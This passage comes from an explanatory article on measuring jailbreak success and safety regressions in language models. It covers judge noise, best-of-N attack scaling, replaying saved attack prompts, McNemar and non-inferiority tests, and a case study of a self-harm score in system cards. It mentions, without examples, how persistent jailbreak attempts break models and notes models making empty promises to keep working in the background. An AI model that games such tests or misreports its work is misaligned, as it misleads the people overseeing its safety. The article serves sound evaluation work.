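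Using the same judge for the plain requests removes this error only if the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of response. It may not be, because attacks can produce strange text. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, one attack succeeded in 96.0 percent of cases according to the refusal-phrase check, the highest rate of the eight attacks, but in only 2.7 percent according to Qwen3-30B, the lowest. When the researchers read 50 of the responses, they found that 31 merely restated the request in English, without refusing or helping.

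This problem affects judge models as well as crude phrase-matching. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judge models on about 5.3 million responses and found that the attack success rates they produced differed by up to 25 percent for some attacks. Evaluators therefore need to read a sample of apparent successes from both the attack and the plain control.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) separate two sources of randomness in these tests. Generation randomness affects which attack prompts a search finds, since a different seed can lead to different prompts. Evaluation randomness affects whether a prompt, once found, counts as a success. They tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard as judges.

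Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. One attack fell from 96 to 80 percent. The attacks' ranking by success rate stayed the same. The drop disappeared with the judge at temperature 0, so the paper attributes it to randomness in the judge. For one attack, the ten-verdict rate was 32 percent at a judge temperature of 1, compared with 86 percent at temperature 0. Some of these results rest on only ten prompts, so a single prompt changes the rate by ten points.

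Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict inflates the success rate, which is right for prompts that a search saved because of one lucky verdict. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row reduces noise, but it also makes the test much harder. A prompt that draws a harmful verdict 90 percent of the time will pass only 35 percent of the time. The ten-verdict rate measures how consistent an attack is, so an evaluator shouldn't treat the difference between it and a one-verdict rate as error.

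### Estimating many attempts from a few

When an attack makes 1,000 attempts per request, a full set of plain resends can take a lot of compute. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 100 attempts per request are enough to predict the success rate at 1,000. They used 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two models and two judges. To establish the true rates, they made 10,000 attempts per request for each of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge.

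The naive method treats each request's success rate in the first 100 attempts as exact, so it predicts that a request with no successes in those attempts will never succeed. Its predictions were off by 12.04 points on average and were almost always too low.

Feng and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution to the compliance probabilities, with parameters α and β. When N is large, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N⁻ᵅ, so their preferred estimate is

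success within N = 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)ᵅ

where n is the number of attempts actually made. Their average error was 1.66 points. In the running example α is 0.1, so ten times as many attempts leave about 79 percent of the unbroken requests still unbroken. The fitted values for the attacks ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, which means that some success rates climb far faster than others.

Differences in α can reverse the ranking of two attacks as the number of attempts grows, even though the attacks themselves don't change. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6 percent of the requests, compared with 75.2 percent for the other attack.

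An evaluator could use the same method to estimate the plain baseline, but with more caution, because Feng and colleagues tested it only on attacks. A beta distribution implies that the model will answer every request if asked often enough, but a model may never answer some plain requests. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula in which a fixed share of requests is unbreakable, so the curve levels off below 100 percent. Leaving that share out could set the predicted baseline too high and hide a real effect of the attack. Even for attacks, the beta distribution passed their statistical checks in only nine of the 12 combinations.

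Spreading attempts over many requests gives better estimates than concentrating them on a few. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

### Failure rates under repeated use

The share of requests broken within N attempts measures how often a persistent attacker succeeds. To estimate how many harmful answers its users will receive, a company needs to multiply the average failure rate per response by the number of requests. Repeated sampling can provide both figures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models and found that 81.7 percent of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three responses at temperature 0. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after about 20 to 50 responses.

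Three refusals are thus weak evidence that a model will keep refusing a request. In the running example, the model would still answer about 29 percent of the requests it had refused three times out of three if each were tried another 100 times.

In the stress-testing study mentioned earlier, Broadwater compared two of the models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B, on 90 prompts. With three responses per prompt, their safety scores were nearly equal, at 0.978 and 0.989. With 100 responses per prompt, their failure rates were 19.5 and 7.8 percent. Broadwater takes this as evidence that a few samples can hide large differences in risk.

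Sampling more responses makes an average more precise but doesn't raise or lower it, so the number of samples can't be the whole reason. The two measures also score responses differently. A response that neither refused nor gave harmful content lost half a point in the safety score but counted as a full failure in the later rate, and such responses made up most of Gemma's failures. The rates for harmful responses alone were 5.4 and 1.3 percent. But applying the safety score's rules to the 100-response results gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, both well below the reported scores, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

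The share of prompts that fail at least once rises with the number of responses, as Broadwater found for every model. An evaluator who filters prompts on a few responses and then counts any failure among many will see a decline in safety even if the model has not changed.

### Keeping the benefit of conditional attack rates

Restricting an attack test to refused requests is still useful because it excludes harmful answers that the model would have given without an attack. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, Vicuna answered 24 percent of Nguyen and colleagues' plain requests on the first attempt. Three of the attacks scored between 32 and 34 percent on Vicuna, but much of that success needed no attack.

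The evaluator can keep this benefit by adding a matched control:

1. Send every request once and keep the ones that the model refuses.
2. Send each kept request N more times, unaltered, in new conversations.
3. Run the attack on the same requests with N attempts each.
4. Report both success rates and the difference between them.

In the running example with ten attempts, resending alone broke 18.5 percent of the kept requests, so an attack that broke 30 percent would have added 11.5 points. The results for each request are also worth keeping, because they show which requests the attack broke and resending did not.

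As with any control re-run, dropping the requests the model answers in step 2 would be a second round of selection. About 733 of the 900 requests would remain, and the model would answer about 6 percent of them if given ten more plain attempts at each.

Another design needs no filter. The evaluator gives all the requests N plain attempts and N attempts under attack, and calculates

(attack success − plain success) / (1 − plain success)

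In the example, ten plain attempts per request succeed on 26 percent of the full set. If the attack succeeded on 40 percent, it would have gained 14 of the 74 points still available, or 19 percent. Like a conditional rate, this figure excludes successes that occur without an attack, but it does so on average and never uses a single noisy result to classify a request. The two designs require about the same number of responses. With ten attempts per request, both need 10,000 plain responses for 1,000 requests, and the filter saves only a tenth of the attack's attempts.

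### Replaying attacks that worked once

Developers often save successful attack prompts and run them on the next version of a model to check whether it is still vulnerable. Here the prompts are selected because the earlier version failed on them, partly by luck, so the new version looks better even if nothing has changed. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) measured this effect by resending prompts that had obtained a harmful answer 100 more times to the same model at temperature 1. The prompts worked again only 30 percent of the time for text, 25 percent for images and 15 percent for audio. Among six models tested with text, the rate ranged from about 15 percent for Gemini Pro to 46 percent for Claude Sonnet.

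If a developer saved those text prompts and ran each one once more without changing anything, about 70 percent would fail. The developer could easily mistake this for evidence that the model now blocked most known attacks. At temperature 0, the overall replay rates were only slightly higher, but individual prompts tended to work either nearly every time or hardly ever.

The more attempts a success took, the less likely it is to replay. In the running example, a request that the model answered on the first attempt has an expected 55 percent chance of being answered on the next. If the model refused nine times and answered on the tenth, the expected chance is 10 percent. This calculation does not exactly fit an attack that rewords its prompt on every attempt, but a success that took thousands of attempts is still likely to owe more to luck than one that came on the first.

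Before using a saved attack to check a new model, the developer should therefore retest it on the old one. The developer should replay each prompt several times, perhaps ten or more, in new conversations and at the temperature users will get. The original success should not count towards the result. The developer then runs the same number of replays on the new model, with the same judge, and compares the attack's success rate with its rate in the old model's replays instead of with 100 percent.

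Monteuuis and colleagues suggest saving a prompt only after it has succeeded several times in a row, which is a stricter rule. When they raised the requirement from one success to ten, the share of prompts that later passed ten verdicts rose by 12 to 30 points. The saved set is more dependable under this rule, but it is still selected on success. In the running example, a request that the model has answered ten times out of ten has an expected 92 percent chance of being answered again, so a fresh baseline for the old model is still necessary.

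The stricter rule also discards attacks that work one time in ten, which are still useful to anyone willing to try ten times. It is better to keep them and record their replay rates. A drop from 10 percent of replays on the old model to 2 percent on the new one is progress that a set containing only dependable attacks would not show.

Fresh replays remove the effect of luck, but the prompts still reflect the old model's particular weaknesses, as with OpenAI's static jailbreak set. A lower replay rate shows that the new model resists these prompts better. To find out whether it resists attacks better in general, the developer has to run a new search against each model with the same number of attempts.

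## Deciding whether a model or an item has regressed

After running the same items on an old and a new model, an evaluator must decide whether the new one is really less safe. In the running example of 1,000 items, two runs of an unchanged model produce about 45 flips from pass to fail and 45 from fail to pass. After the update that multiplies every pass probability by 0.95, the expected counts are 88 and 43. The decision depends on how much the two counts differ, given the total number of flips.

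### McNemar's test

McNemar's test (1947) ignores every item that got the same grade both times, because such an item favors neither model. If the models are equally safe, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so we would expect 65 or 66 losses in 131 flips, with a standard deviation of 5.7. The update produced 88 losses, almost four standard deviations more. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the models are equally safe, is about 0.0001.

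The test assumes that items can flip either way, so it fails if the evaluator keeps only the 900 passed items and uses their first run as the baseline. An unchanged model then gives about 45 losses and cannot give any gains. The test treats this as 45 heads in a row and returns a p-value below one in a trillion. With a control re-run as the baseline, items can flip either way and the test works.

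In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided version, which tests only for declines, to check whether technical changes had damaged a model. They graded answers to about 25,000 questions for correctness. The table shows four of their tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Change | Questions that flipped | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command run again) | 1.31% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
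| Different graphics processors | 2.73% | +0.14 points | 0.92 |
| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 8.71% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit numbers in the attention cache | 9.03% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |

The last two changes flipped nearly the same share of questions, but only one made the model worse. A large number of flips is therefore evidence of a regression only if the losses outnumber the gains.

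Chance flips make a real decline harder to detect. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip. In ten runs of one 12,032-question test, 5,604 questions never changed grade, and removing such questions nearly halved the test. But the smaller test missed 11 percent of the flips for one compressed model and 14 percent for another. Like the item selection that Spagliardi and colleagues tried, removing these items is risky for safety tests, because it would drop every request that the old model always refused and so miss any new failures on those requests.

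Readers can't run McNemar's test with only the total scores. Futurism reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found harmful content in 63 of 120 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 52 of 120 from its predecessor, GPT-4o. If both models received the same 120 requests, these totals could come from 11 losses and no gains (p = 0.001) or from 31 losses and 20 gains (p = 0.16).

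### Showing that a model is no worse

A test that finds no significant decline may have been too small to detect one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses an exact McNemar test and calls two models "comparable" in any category where the difference is not statistically significant. The new model scored 5.1 points lower than its predecessor on sexual content, which was significant, but its larger drop of 7.7 points on hateful content was not.

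The extremism category of the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's set of difficult conversations, shows how much such a test can miss. The category probably has 53 conversations, because every extremism score in the May card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from July and OpenAI's August card matches a multiple of 1/53. In the May card, the old model passed all of them and the new one passed 50. Three losses and no gains give a two-sided p-value of 0.25. With no gains, the test needs at least six losses to reach significance at the usual 5 percent level, so even five losses, a fall from 100 to 90.6 percent, would have counted as comparable.

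To show that a new model is no worse, the evaluator must set a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The new model is *non-inferior* if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for its decline lies below the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that this reverses the burden of proof, because the test assumes the new model is unacceptably worse unless the data rule that out.

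The table applies a margin of 2 points to four possible results.

| Test | Lost | Gained | Decline, with 95% interval | Significant decline? | Shown to be within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model, 1,000 items | 45 | 45 | 0 (−1.9 to 1.9) | No | Yes |
| Running example, 1,000 items | 88 | 43 | 4.5 (2.3 to 6.7) | Yes | No |
| Same update, 100 items | 9 | 4 | 5 (−2 to 12) | No | No |
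| Small decline, 10,000 items | 500 | 400 | 1 (0.4 to 1.6) | Yes | Yes |

The test of 100 items is inconclusive, although the evaluator could truthfully report no significant decline. The test of 10,000 items shows a real decline that is too small to matter by the evaluator's chosen standard.

The losses and gains in the first row happen to be equal, but they often differ by chance, so an unchanged model would pass the non-inferiority test only about 56 percent of the time. With five runs of each item under each condition, it would pass more than 99 percent of the time.

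The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that the model meets. *PRISM* (2026) used a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the results were in, and it labels that analysis exploratory. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) justifies its margin better. It used 3 points because the smallest gain from moving to a larger model was 5.2 points, and it checked that its verdicts held for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1. A safety margin should depend on how serious the harm is. A 2-point margin might be acceptable for requests for song lyrics but far too wide for requests about nerve agents.

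Small permitted declines can also add up. If each of five releases is allowed to be 2 points worse than the one before, the fifth could be 10 points worse than the model the company started with. The evaluator should therefore also compare each release with a fixed older version.

A related experiment in *TAME* (2026) shows that noisy comparisons can let a system regress. It tested a program that repeatedly edits a prompt and keeps the edits that appear to help. When the program accepted any apparent gain, 45 percent of the accepted edits brought no real improvement, and in seven of ten runs the prompt at some point scored more than 2 points below an earlier version. When the program accepted only edits that improved the score by at least one standard error, no run had a drop that large, and the final gain was about the same.

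### Testing many categories

System cards usually report many categories of harm, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If a developer tests eight unchanged categories at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 34 percent. Readers need to know how many comparisons Anthropic made before they can judge a mixed result like the one in its card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports a gain on biological weapons and declines on surveillance and influence operations.

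Holm's method corrects for multiple tests by requiring stronger evidence when there are more of them. With eight categories, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The correction makes false alarms less likely but also makes real declines easier to miss, and missing a decline may be the worse mistake in a safety test.

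In July, by contrast, OpenAI used a 10 percent significance level without any correction. It had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last response in past ChatGPT conversations and compared its rate of policy violations with GPT-5.5's. One of the two significant changes was a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of responses, which OpenAI judged too small to change the model's overall risk.

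A loose threshold is reasonable for a first screening if the evaluator then reruns the flagged categories on both models. The evaluator should estimate the size of the decline from the new runs only, because some categories were probably flagged partly through bad luck in the first round.

An evaluator may also want one verdict for all the categories. Kübler and colleagues suggest pooling all the flips into a single McNemar test, which works best when the decline is spread across many categories. For a decline concentrated in one category, they take the largest drop in any category, measured in standard errors, and simulate how large it would be by chance. In one comparison, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points and the pooled test was not significant (p = 0.21), but the largest-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014.

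### Has a single item changed?

McNemar's test applies to a whole set of items. To decide whether one item has changed, an evaluator needs repeated runs of that item. Cacioli borrowed a method from clinical psychology, where therapists use the Reliable Change Index to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain. Jacobson and Truax introduced it in 1991. For a test item, it is

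RCI = (new pass rate − old pass rate) / S

where S is the standard error of the difference. Each model's measurement error is the standard deviation of its item scores times √(1 − reliability), and S is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, described earlier, used 2,000 questions and ten answers to each. Cacioli also compared Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen 3 8B. The reliability of the ten-answer scores was 0.973 and 0.966 for the two Llama models and 0.988 and 0.996 for the two Qwen models. For single answers, it ranged from 0.735 to 0.958. S was 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen. Since the scores move in tenths, a question in either pair had to change by at least two answers in ten for the change to count.

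In the Qwen pair, 306 questions improved and 254 got worse, while average accuracy rose by 2.8 points. The Llama figures are inconsistent. The paper excludes questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, which leaves 952. In one place it reports that 44.7 percent of these (426) reliably changed, and in another that 62.1 percent did (591, of which 321 improved and 270 got worse). The extra 165 may be questions that changed by exactly two answers in ten, just over the threshold, but the paper does not explain the difference.

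Cacioli reports that improvements and deteriorations in the Llama pair were both more common than chance would allow, with 229 as the limit for each. That limit is about what we would get by tossing a coin for the direction of each of 426 changes, so it doesn't apply to counts that add up to 591. The percentages for the full set of questions imply 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, and neither exceeds 229. It is therefore safer to say that between 21 and 30 percent of all 2,000 questions changed.

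The comparison with single runs uses the smaller count of 425 reliably changed questions. The single runs missed 179 of these, or 42 percent. If the larger count is right, they missed between 44 and 58 percent. Of the 329 single-run flips, 83, or 25 percent, were not reliable changes. The paper mistakenly describes these 83 as a quarter of the unchanged questions, but only about 5 percent of the unchanged questions flipped.

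The index is weak for borderline items because it uses the same S for every question, although chance variation is greatest when a model is about equally likely to pass or fail. An unchanged question with a pass probability of 0.5 would differ by two or more answers in ten about half the time, and one at 0.9 would do so about a quarter of the time. Cacioli acknowledges that noise varies between questions and suggests that a beta-binomial model would handle this better. An evaluator can also use an exact test on each item, such as Fisher's. Under that test, an item that passed ten times in ten has to fall to five in ten before the decline is significant at the 5 percent level.

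### Why the strongest items declined

Llama 3.1 scored lower than Llama 3 on 105 of the 187 questions where Llama 3 had scored at least 0.8, and higher on none. Measurement noise can explain very little of this. The scores have a reliability of 0.973, so we would expect a question that scored 0.9 to fall by only 1.4 percentage points if the same model answered it another ten times.

Among the strong questions, those Llama 3 scored 0.8 or more on, only those at exactly 0.8 could have counted as improved, because a score of 0.9 or 1.0 cannot rise by two answers in ten. The exclusions also made declines look more common than they were. Llama 3 answered 524 questions correctly every time, and Cacioli dropped those that Llama 3.1 also always got right. Restoring them brings the number of strong questions to at least 524, of which at most 20 percent declined, compared with 56 percent in the reduced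 set.

The remaining declines are probably mostly real and reflect consistent strengths of Llama 3 that Llama 3.1 lacked. If Cacioli had sorted the questions by Llama 3.1's scores instead, the questions with the highest scores would have seemed to improve.

### OpenAI's August 2026 update

The statistically significant self-harm regression described earlier appeared when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. In long simulated conversations, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3 to 9.9 percent, but OpenAI saw no matching rise in its online experiments. OpenAI's other self-harm tests help narrow down the explanation.

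| Self-harm test | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long simulated conversations | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Last response in a fixed conversation | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Images with text | 0.894 | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.909 |
| Users under 18 | 0.982 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |

The June score in the first row stands out. Sol did worse than the June update but better than the May update, so whether it regressed depends on which update it is compared with.

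Luck could have raised the June score, especially if OpenAI chose that version from several candidates (the winner's curse). Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, measured this effect in accuracy tests and found that reusing the winner's original score as the baseline made the next update look 1.07 to 1.75 points worse than it was. They point out that this bias protects a developer from approving an update that brings no improvement, but it causes false alarms for someone looking for regressions. Still, luck probably doesn't explain the whole June result, because scores also rose on two of the other three self-harm tests.

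OpenAI may instead have tuned the June update to the test. It writes that these simulations "have enabled continued improvements in safety performance", so its developers have used them as a guide. A model trained to handle particular simulated users could score very well with them and less well with real people. Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) lists better use of context over several turns among the update's announced aims, but nothing about self-harm. This is weak evidence either way, since a product announcement may leave out safety training.

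There are also signs of a real decline. Both August models scored below the June update in OpenAI's tests of mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot too, which use the same kind of simulation. But Sol almost matched the June update on the fixed conversations. This suggests that the new models had become weaker specifically in long conversations, although a test tuned to the June update could produce the same pattern.

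The online result does not rule out a real decline, because serious failures are rare in ordinary use. In OpenAI's July simulation of real traffic, 2 or 3 responses in 10,000 broke its mental health policy. If the rate tripled from 2 to 6 in 10,000, an experiment would need about 40,000 graded responses from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 with the same probability would take about 390,000 from each. OpenAI reports no sample size for its online experiments. It also ran the simulated conversations without the additional safeguards that protect ChatGPT users, and those safeguards may have stopped some of the extra failures online.

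The judge could also cause a drop in score. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on hateful content, the score fell significantly, from 0.943 to 0.868. The company found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The July card gives the same model a score of 1.000. An evaluator who reads only the new model's failures will correct only the errors that made it look worse, so the same people should read both models' failures without knowing which model wrote them.

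| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The June score was lucky | New runs of the June update score well below 0.967 on the same simulations |
| OpenAI tuned the June update to the test | Its lead over Sol disappears with newly written simulated users |
| Sol is worse, but failures are too rare to see online | Sol also trails with new simulated users, and a larger sample of real self-harm conversations shows more failures |
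| Safeguards stop the extra failures | The gap closes when OpenAI repeats the test with the safeguards on |
| The judge misreads Sol's responses | Human readers overturn more of Sol's failures than the June update's |

OpenAI could also check whether its online measure improved in June, when the simulated score rose by 11.5 points. If the online measure did not change then, the lack of change in August means little.

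### Rare and severe failures

An evaluator who knows about regression to the mean may be too quick to attribute a decline to it. The false decline it produces has a maximum size, and a control run can measure how large that decline is. Without the maximum or the measurement, an evaluator who calls a decline probable noise is guessing.

Treating a nonsignificant difference as evidence of no regression is most dangerous when failures are rare and severe. Suppose the old model refused all of 1,000 requests for help with mass-casualty weapons and the new one gives usable instructions for four. With four losses and no gains, the p-value is 0.125, so a report could call the models comparable. Yet anyone can read the four responses and confirm that the new model gave the instructions. It is still uncertain how often the new model does this and whether the old one sometimes did too.

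To find out, the evaluator should run those four requests perhaps 100 more times on each model and leave out the original results, because they were used to choose the requests. If the new model fails 20 times in 100 on one request and the old model fails once, the new model is clearly less safe on that request. The evaluator should respond to that danger without waiting for a statistically significant difference across the full set.

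Seeing no failures is also weak evidence, as *When benchmark inferences do not compose* notes in an example about legal memos. After 200 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Standard errors can also mislead, because the formula for the net change gives zero when no item flips. OpenAI had a similar problem when it tested how well a monitor could spot a model's empty promises to keep working in the background. An apparent regression rested on only two to five cases per data point, and OpenAI warned that error bars can look too small with so few cases.

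For severe harms, a fixed limit on the failure rate is more useful than a comparison with the old model because it catches failures that both models share, which a count of flips misses. In the legal example, a law firm accepts a defect rate of up to 3 percent, judged by a one-sided 95 percent bound. One defect in 200 memos is acceptable because the rate is probably below 2.35 percent. Two defects leave the question open because the bound rises to 3.11 percent, and 18 are clearly too many. The firm also rejects any use in which even one citation to an untraceable source survives review.

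### What to report

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* recommends that developers keep the results for each item, so that others can check later claims, and suggests giving auditors controlled access if the data are sensitive. A published comparison of two models should include:

1. How the evaluator chose the items, and whether earlier results from either model or a close relative influenced the choice.
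2. Which run supplied the baseline, and whether the same run also selected the items.
3. The number of items that passed both times, failed both times, were lost and were gained, for the whole test and for each category.
4. The number of runs and attempts per item, and the number of separate conversations if the score counts messages.
5. The share of items that flipped between two runs of the old model.
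6. The net change with its confidence interval, and the margin, with the reason for it and the date the evaluator set it.
7. The number of comparisons, any correction for them, and which declines appeared again in new runs.
8. The judge and its version, how many flips people read for each model, and how many grades they overturned.
9. Every severe failure, with its failure rate in repeated runs on both models.
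10. The exact model versions, temperature and test dates, and whether the product's safeguards were on.
11. The sample size of any online experiment, and the smallest increase in failures it could have detected.
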